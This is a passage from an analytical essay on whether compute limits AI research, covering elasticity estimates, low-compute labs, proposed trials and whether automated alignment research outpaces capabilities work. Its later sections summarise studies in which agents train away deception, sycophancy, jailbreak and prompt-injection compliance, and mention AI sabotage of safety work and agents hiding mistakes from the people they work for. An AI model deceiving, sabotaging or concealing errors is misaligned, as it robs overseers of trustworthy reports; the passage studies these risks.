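| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None | 0% |

A modest difference in σ greatly changes how much compute the company needs. At σ = 0.5, it would need at least half of its compute however many automated researchers it ran, while at 0.8 the minimum is about 6%.

Past spending rules out a σ as low as 0.5 if the input is simply compute. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude. If it has grown a hundredfold since compute and researchers mattered equally, then with σ = 0.5 another 1% of compute would now add only 0.01% to research effort, and a sensible company would devote about 1% of its research spending to compute. But MiniMax and Z.ai spend two and a half to three times as much on research compute as on their entire staff.

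This objection doesn't hold if the input is measured as the number of large experiments. Final runs have grown along with research compute, so a company today can't necessarily run more experiments near full scale than it could ten years ago. The spending record is therefore compatible with a low elasticity of substitution between labour and large experiments.

### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for both versions of the input. Their method assumes that a company buys compute and labour until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research effort. With the constant-elasticity formula, this gives

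ln(*K* ÷ *H*) = σ ln(*w* ÷ *r*) + constant

where *w* is the cost of a researcher and *r* is the price of compute. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using about 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2.

For the second version, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments the company can afford:

*N* = *x* × *K* ÷ *T*

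*T* is the compute of the company's training run, and *x* is the inverse of *f*, the smallest useful fraction of the final run in the earlier formula. If a thousandth is enough, *x* is 1,000. A near-frontier experiment therefore costs *rT* ÷ *x*, which rises as training runs grow, and the equation becomes

ln(*K* ÷ *H*) = σ ln(*w* ÷ *r*) + (1 − σ) ln *T* + constant

The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include all staff, not only researchers. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's models from Epoch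 AI's database and assumed that research compute was always a third of the total, because a press report had given OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute as 1:3 in 2024.

Their main estimate of σ is 2.58 with raw compute and −0.10 with near-frontier experiments. A value of 2.58 means that labour easily replaces compute. A negative value is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

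| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour cost | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively the same in every case, but the raw-compute estimate of 0.89 is slightly below 1, the Cobb-Douglas value. That estimate came from changing only how prices were calculated.

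The two versions conflict because the price of a FLOP has fallen while the price of a frontier-sized experiment has risen. In an invented example, wages stay flat while compute becomes ten times cheaper. A company's training runs and research compute both grow a thousandfold, and its staff grows tenfold. Compute per person has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ = 2. But the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, so experiments per person have fallen tenfold. Each experiment uses a thousand times as much compute and therefore costs a hundred times as much, so measuring by experiments gives σ = 0.5. Either way, the company spends a growing share of its money on compute, which is a sign of substitutes if compute is getting cheaper and of complements if experiments are getting more expensive.

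Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate, and it does. But their data can't support this test, because they calculated research compute as a third of training compute. Any random variation in a company's training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation. The regression attributes that variation to *T*, which lowers the estimate of σ even if the raw-compute version is correct. The remaining variation shows only whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive. They didn't, but this is far from showing that labour can't replace experiments.

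Whitfill and Wu acknowledge part of this problem, calling research compute their coarsest variable and warning that the second estimate could be badly wrong. A ratio that is wrong by a constant factor would not matter, because the factor is absorbed into the constant, but a ratio that changes over time would cause errors. Between two generations of the Allen Institute's models, development went from using about as much compute as the final runs to using 4.6 times as much.

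Neither estimate captures the effect of better small-scale methods either. If *x* is fixed, it is also absorbed into the constant. But scaling laws, muP and good proxy benchmarks increase *x*, and automated researchers might increase it further. Even with σ at 0, research effort would rise in proportion to *x*, so a company that learned to extrapolate from experiments half the size could do twice as much research on the same chips, if it had enough staff to run the extra experiments.

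Whitfill and Wu wanted σ because it determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. In their model, algorithms of quality *A* improve at the rate

θ × *A*^φ × *Q*^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how much harder or easier it gets to find improvements as algorithms get better, and λ, at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the company run more automated researchers, which raises *Q*. If σ is above 1, progress on fixed hardware accelerates without limit when φ + λ is above 1, which they think is possible. If σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on *Q* and the condition becomes φ > 1. A fixed staff of human researchers would then also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

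### What a cut in compute would do

With so little known about σ, forecasters often assume Cobb-Douglas and guess the exponent. One comment under the LessWrong copy of Josephson's article works out what would happen if a company had five times less compute. With human researchers and an exponent of 0.5, progress slows by a factor of

5^0.5 ≈ 2.2

The comment also derives an exponent of 0.43 from a survey behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, and this gives a factor of 2.0.

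If AI systems do all the research, the cut also reduces the number of researchers, because they run on the same chips. They still think as fast as before, and a fivefold loss of parallel workers does less harm than a fivefold loss of speed. The comment gives parallel labour half the exponent of speed, or 0.25, so the slowdown is

5^(0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 3.3

It rounds this up to 3.5 because experiment compute would probably matter more once labour is abundant, and because a chip shortage might also slow the automated researchers. A company limited mainly by the supply of outside data would slow down less.

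The exponent of 0.5 may be too low. Douglas's guess of a fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute implies 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5, although his interviewer called it an elasticity of 0.5. Company spending gives a similar figure. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that divides its spending optimally devotes a share γ to compute, which puts γ at about 0.75 for MiniMax and 0.71 for Z.ai. These are probably underestimates, because they count all staff as researchers. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, cutting compute to a fifth slows human research about threefold and automated research about fourfold.

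These exponents describe small changes around current budgets and are unreliable for a hundredfold change. At that scale, whether σ is 0.8 or 1 matters far more than whether γ is 0.5 or 0.7.

### Companies with little compute

Some companies do research with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If the leaders could do without most of their experiments, MiniMax and Z.ai should be able to keep up.

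Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have stayed fairly close to the top closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lags by about three months on general benchmarks. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

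With a tenth of the compute and an exponent of 0.5, a company working alone would progress about a third as fast as the leaders and fall another eight months behind each year. But Epoch AI finds a roughly constant lag between open models and the frontier. Either compute matters much less than the exponent implies, or the companies behind open models are getting some of their progress from elsewhere.

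Epoch AI considers three ways that labs with less compute could make up the difference. One is to find improvements faster than the leaders. Scarcity may push these labs to try risky ideas that save compute, and a failed attempt wastes less when the training run is small. But the leaders also have strong researchers, can test whether ideas scale, and gain more from improvements that work best in large runs. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably innovate faster.

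Developers can also copy each other's methods, which spares them many failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. Even with copying, companies have to do a lot of testing, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on experiments and other development as on final runs.

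Epoch AI finds the most convincing explanation to be distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Smaller models distilled from R1 still fall short of it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scores 71.5%, while its distilled models score 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and that all three routes together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap.

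The progress of companies that copy the leaders doesn't measure how much experiment compute the frontier needs. A company that copies advances at the leader's pace, however little research it does itself, but with a delay. If the leaders cut their own experiments to the same level, the followers would have no one ahead of them to copy.

A small final run at one of these companies can also be a poor guide to how much compute its experiments used. Josephson compares DeepSeek-V3's final run, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours, with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on somewhat better chips. DeepSeek got strong results with a design that relied on several efficiency improvements, and the 2.8 million GPU-hours don't include the experiments used to find and test them.

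A sudden loss of chips would be more informative than a permanent shortage. The Business Times reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If progress per release stays the same, the pace of progress would halve. That corresponds to losing three quarters of the company's compute if pace scales with compute to the power 0.5, or about 63% if the exponent is 0.7. This is a forecast from unnamed sources, and part of the delay would come from slower final runs rather than fewer experiments.

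Moonshot also seems to have more compute than its reputation suggests. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the US government's allegation that the company bought systems with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and rented time on foreign clouds. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal to rent 32 servers that use a banned Blackwell chip, based on documents that Moonshot disputes. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, about the size of one of Josephson's mid-scale experiments. Outsiders don't know how much compute such companies have, so it is hard to say how much they achieve per chip.

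### More AI labour at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's experience tests whether more labour speeds up progress, since AI systems have added labour there on a large scale. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab saw no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

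This account fits the view that compute limits progress, but it would also fit if the AI systems had not yet added much labour. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If AI had doubled the lab's effective labour, progress would be only 23% faster with a labour exponent of 0.3, and an index of this kind might not show the difference. The account also doesn't separate compute for experiments from compute for the final run. A larger final run would have raised Argon's score even if research had not sped up.

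A few weeks later the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave more credit to AI. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly doing well again?", 2026) reports that he attributed the recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Argon was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the closest Gemini had come to the frontier since February. Both explanations could be partly right, as extra compute makes additional labour more productive, but neither comes with figures that would let an outsider work out how much each factor contributed.

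### Experiments that could measure the need

Company records can't settle the question because compute, staff, ambition and hardware prices have all grown together. An experiment could vary one at a time. A November 2025 article in Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress* argues for such experiments, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

The most direct design randomly assigns compute budgets to research teams and measures how much each team improves a standard training recipe in a fixed time. Improvement could be measured as the compute-equivalent gain of the team's final recipe, which accounts for overlap between improvements. Comparing teams with different budgets gives the marginal value of compute. To estimate σ, the trial also has to vary labour. With γ = 0.5, a team with ten times the labour and the usual compute should achieve 3.2 times as much research if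 σ is 1 and 1.8 times as much if σ is 0.5. A third group with ten times the labour and ten times the compute would show how much effort is wasted when more people work in parallel.

Human teams differ a lot in skill, so a trial would need many of them to detect differences between conditions, and that would be expensive. AI agents would make this easier. An experimenter can run identical copies of one agent hundreds of times, change the number of copies or the compute budget, and repeat the trial with the next model. Automated researchers are also the kind of labour the safety argument is about.

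Such a trial would have to end with a test at a much larger scale, because teams with small budgets may find improvements that work only on small models, and tests on small models would count these as successes. A company could randomly sample both the changes its teams accepted and those they rejected after small runs, then test them in a run a hundred or a thousand times larger. The rejected changes matter most because the historical record doesn't contain them. If very few of them help at scale, the smallest runs are enough for screening, and companies need less experiment compute than their budgets suggest.

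Another proposal is to measure how much progress comes from training data rather than from algorithms, since small runs predict the effects of data changes less reliably than those of algorithm changes. The experiment that combined old and new model recipes with old and new texts is a first step toward this for pretraining.

Directly testing whether small-scale results carry over to frontier scale requires a frontier-sized run, which only a handful of companies can afford. Those companies already have much of the evidence in their logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could check, without using any new compute, how often their small-scale tests predicted the results of later large runs.

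## Whether safety research keeps its compute advantage

Several AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plan to have AI systems do much of their future safety research. A company would first build AI that can do research but is not yet powerful enough to threaten humanity, then use it to speed up alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Several individual safety researchers have similar plans. Michael Dickens calls the idea "alignment bootstrapping" in a 2025 essay, *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* He doubts that companies would carry out these plans, because the leading company will probably be only a few months ahead of its closest rival and so will be tempted to keep its automated researchers working on capabilities.

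Some readers replied that safety research could still gain more than capabilities research. One pointed out that if a company now spending 5% of its resources on alignment kept doing so, its alignment research would speed up along with its capabilities research. Alignment research might even speed up more, because safety research currently seems to be limited more by people than by chips. Some of it is also pure theory and needs no compute, whereas capabilities research is harder to do without experiments. Another reader couldn't think of any safety experiment close in size to the training of a frontier model. If there are none, a large increase in labour could help safety more than capabilities, even if most of the labour went to capabilities.

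Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the same shortage in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic's alignment team. They write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. This is one team's view, and the team was building a tool to relieve the shortage. A team that is short of people can also still make good use of more chips.

### Safety research that uses a lot of compute

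One reader offered a counterexample from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tried to break down the internal numbers of Claude 3 Sonnet into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They trained three sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a long list of features and rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few of them at a time. The three had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest list. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models".

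The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows in proportion to the number of features times the number of training steps. In these experiments, the best number of steps grew almost as fast as the number of features. If a complete list of features required a hundred times as many features and 60 times as many steps, training would take 6,000 times the compute for just one layer of the model.

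Templeton and colleagues called this untenable and wrote that the field had to find much more efficient algorithms. Their estimate is for a complete list of features, which many safety questions don't need. They found features related to deception and to dangerous content without one. The example shows that safety research could use a great deal of compute, but it gives little evidence of how much faster the field as a whole would progress with more.

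Dickens raised a different objection in the discussion, which was that Anthropic has said it needs to build frontier models to do safety research on them, and this suggests the research would need more compute as models grow. How much more depends on what the researchers do with the models. If they run or fine-tune a model the company has trained, their own experiments can be small, although they have to wait for the model. But to test whether a change to the pretraining text removes a dangerous behaviour, they may have to pretrain models repeatedly, and their experiments would then be as large as those of capabilities researchers.

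### The advantage in numbers

Suppose automated researchers give a company 100 times as much labour in both fields but no new chips. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the exponents on compute and labour add up to 1. If the compute exponent is 0.5 for capabilities research and 0.2 for safety research, the speed-ups are

capabilities: 100^0.5 = 10

safety: 100^0.8 ≈ 40

Safety research speeds up four times as much as capabilities research. It would keep pace even if its labour grew only 18-fold while capabilities labour grew 100-fold, because 18^0.8 is about 10, which is also the speedup for capabilities research.

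Both exponents are assumptions. Guesses and spending data suggest values between about 0.4 and 0.75 for capabilities research, but nobody has published an estimate for safety research. If the capabilities exponent were 0.7, capabilities research would speed up only fourfold, and safety research would have a tenfold advantage.

Better small-scale experiments could change this result in two ways. Some methods let labour do the work of compute, as when many tiny experiments replace one large run. This lowers the compute exponent of capabilities research. At 0.3, the speed-up becomes

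100^0.7 ≈ 25

and the advantage of safety research falls from 4 to 1.6. Its labour would then have to grow about 56-fold to keep pace.

Other methods, such as muP, reduce the compute for each experiment without adding labour, which multiplies the company's effective compute. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, ten times the effective compute makes capabilities research about 3.2 times as fast, whether or not the extra labour has arrived. The extra labour still speeds up capabilities research tenfold, so safety research's advantage remains fourfold. But if the automated researchers invent the better methods, the two gains come together, and capabilities research would be 32 times as fast as today, compared with 40 times for safety research.

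The picture changes if labour and compute are strong complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on compute *K* and labour *H*, capabilities research effort is

*Q* = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ *K* + 0.5 ÷ *H*)

Increasing labour 100-fold with the same compute raises *Q* from 1 to only 1.98. With ten times the effective compute, the same increase in labour raises *Q* from 1.82 to 18.2, a tenfold speed-up. For safety research, where compute has a weight of 0.2, the same increase in labour gives a 4.8-fold speed-up without better experiments.

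The table compares the pace of research at 100 times today's labour to the pace at today's labour, with the same experimental methods in both cases.

| Assumption | Capabilities speed-up | Safety speed-up | Ratio of safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, compute exponents 0.5 and 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Capabilities exponent falls to 0.3 | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Cobb-Douglas, 10 times the effective compute in capabilities | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
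| Strong complements, compute weights 0.5 and 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Strong complements, 10 times the effective compute in capabilities | 10 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Strong complements, 10 times the effective compute in both | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |

If compute is a hard limit in both fields and only capabilities researchers learn to work with smaller experiments, capabilities research gains twice as much from automation as safety research. Safety research keeps its advantage if safety researchers learn to do the same.

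The calculation leaves out the chips that the automated researchers run on. If they used half of each field's compute, then in the Cobb-Douglas case capabilities research would slow by 29% and safety research by 13%, so safety research's advantage would rise from 4 to 4.9.

### Small models in safety research

Safety researchers already use many of the same small-scale methods. Templeton and colleagues, for example, varied the number of features and training steps when training sparse autoencoders and found that the loss fell roughly as a power of compute. The best learning rate also fell as a power of compute, and they extrapolated this trend to choose learning rates for the larger runs.

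Much alignment research takes place entirely on small models. Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's judgements serve as training labels for a stronger model. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

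(student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the share of the gap recovered is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel and reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in compute and model access, or $22 per agent-hour. The safety argument depends on problems like this one, where a company can turn plentiful AI labour into results with few chips.

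Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied a similar system to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with a harmful request). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, used it to train an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score.

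The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean as its score. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring others. The monitoring system rejected methods that trained on benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

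The agents improved all ten behaviours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced safety researchers submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't test and revise it, so the comparison favours the agents.

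All this took very little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training with all of them, at half an hour each, would take about 800 GPU-hours. A cluster the size of the one that trained Olmo 3 could do that in less than an hour, although testing the trained models takes extra time.

Cheaper labour is also raising compute's share of research costs, so safety research's low share today may not last. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If a GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it accounts for 1% to 2% of the combined cost when one person uses one GPU, but 27% to 43% when one agent does. A company that added many more agents would soon spend more on the agents' experiments than it now spends on its human safety researchers.

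More searching also brought smaller gains in more realistic tests. Chen and colleagues ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios meant to elicit bad behaviour from another and a judge scores the worst response from 1 (safest) to 10. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the untrained model scored 8.7. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 2.5, and the winning method to 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. The audits covered only four methods for each of these two failures, too few to show whether returns level off. But if the benchmarks stop tracking real behaviour at some point, extra labour won't help much after that.

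Results depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. When one team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. In pretraining, capabilities researchers can rely on the loss, which is a better proxy for what they want to improve.

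The small tests can also miss damage to other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but their check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### Whether the fixes work on large models

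Chen and colleagues retrained larger models with the winning method for each failure, and the improvement held in all ten cases. The larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters as the ones the agents had worked on. This is encouraging, but capabilities researchers attempt larger jumps. For example, the proxy used to tune GPT-3's hyperparameters was 168 times smaller than its target. The larger models in the alignment study could have had at most about 33 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

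In the one test at production scale, Wen and colleagues took a method that had recovered 0.78 of the performance gap on their small models and tried it in training Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences between two answers to correct the weak model's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to correct much. The researchers suspect that they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, and they tried only one way.

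Size may not have been the obstacle here. Another of the agents' methods worked on chat and mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's unaided judgements were much worse. Wen and colleagues conclude that such methods exploit particular features of the models and data the agents used to find them. A company would therefore have to retest each method in its own setting, as it does with pretraining improvements.

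Safety researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by working on the large model from the start. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and gave another 12 the same task on a model with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100s. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. Each group occupied 16,128 GPU-hours, or about 47 for each version of the smaller model that the agents submitted for scoring. That is roughly a hundred times the half-hour of training in the main study, but a company could still afford it easily.

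They also tested the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. This time the agent was Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, and it could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

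The experiment says nothing about carrying fixes from small models to large ones, since the agent searched on the large model itself. It does show that an experiment on a frontier model can be far smaller than a frontier training run. Suppose a model has 1 trillion active parameters and each of the 2,400 examples has 1,000 tokens. By the 6*pd* rule, one pass through the data takes

6 × 10¹² × 2.4 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

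which is about 16 hours on one H100 at 25% utilisation. In practice, many chips would share the work for a few minutes, since the model is too large for one. GPT-4o's final run used about 700,000 times as much, even by the low estimate. The audits add compute, though probably not thousands of times more.

The comparison with the released model is less impressive than it looks, because the agent tuned its data against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's full alignment training has to cover many behaviours that the audit doesn't measure. The early version had also received some training on alignment-related data. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of their fixes still work after long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies now train models to work as agents.

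That last gap could greatly increase the compute that safety research needs. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when models work on their own for days, and researchers might need many long runs to observe them reliably. If so, researchers could no longer run a safety experiment in half an hour on one GPU. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

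### Reasons other than compute

A compute advantage doesn't help if automated researchers do poor safety work or if nobody can tell whether the work is good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, which includes much capabilities research, people check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether the data fit the hypothesis. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, they have little to go on except thinking carefully about the argument.

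Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is normal science, and that companies should automate this part first and use it to get better at judging the rest. But some alignment research is conceptual, including much of the theory that needs no compute. People would therefore find it hardest to check AI systems' work in the part of safety research that best fits the argument from cheap labour.

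Drawing on Carlsmith's distinction, one forecaster on an online AI safety forum concluded that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do. The forecaster scored five areas of each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up sooner. The scores combine the forecaster's own judgements with those of three AI models. The table shows the average scores across the five areas in each field.

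| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour, not compute, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of deliberate sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
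| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Safety research has a large advantage on compute, but its disadvantage on feedback outweighs it, and the remaining factors also favour capabilities research. The weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for the two fields to score equally. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and warns that the results are sensitive to the weights, which are personal judgements.

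Better small-scale experiments would widen the gap. Research on pretraining algorithms has the lowest compute score of all ten areas, 2.1, which lowers its overall score to 5.4. Three of the five safety areas score higher overall: interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and AI control (methods for getting safe work out of AI systems that developers don't trust). If small experiments eased the compute shortage enough to raise pretraining's compute score to 5.3, the forecaster's score for training-efficiency research, its overall score would rise to about 6.3, higher than that of any safety area.

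In the discussion of the forecast, one reader argued that capabilities research will lose its feedback advantage as models improve. Once a model can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better also takes a long time, unless researchers find a faster proxy. Pretraining already has one, the loss, but most other areas don't. Safety researchers have never been able to run the most direct test, which would be to give an AI system enough power to take over and see whether it does. They have always relied on indirect tests, many of which are short.

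This reader thinks future safety experiments can stay short, while Chen and colleagues fear that the most important failures will show up only in long runs. Both could be right about different failures. Researchers can test in minutes whether a model complies with a jailbreak, but they may need to watch an agent for days to learn whether it hides mistakes from the people it works for. To keep the longer experiments small, safety researchers would need short tests that predict long-run behaviour, and Chen and colleagues list the search for such tests as future work.
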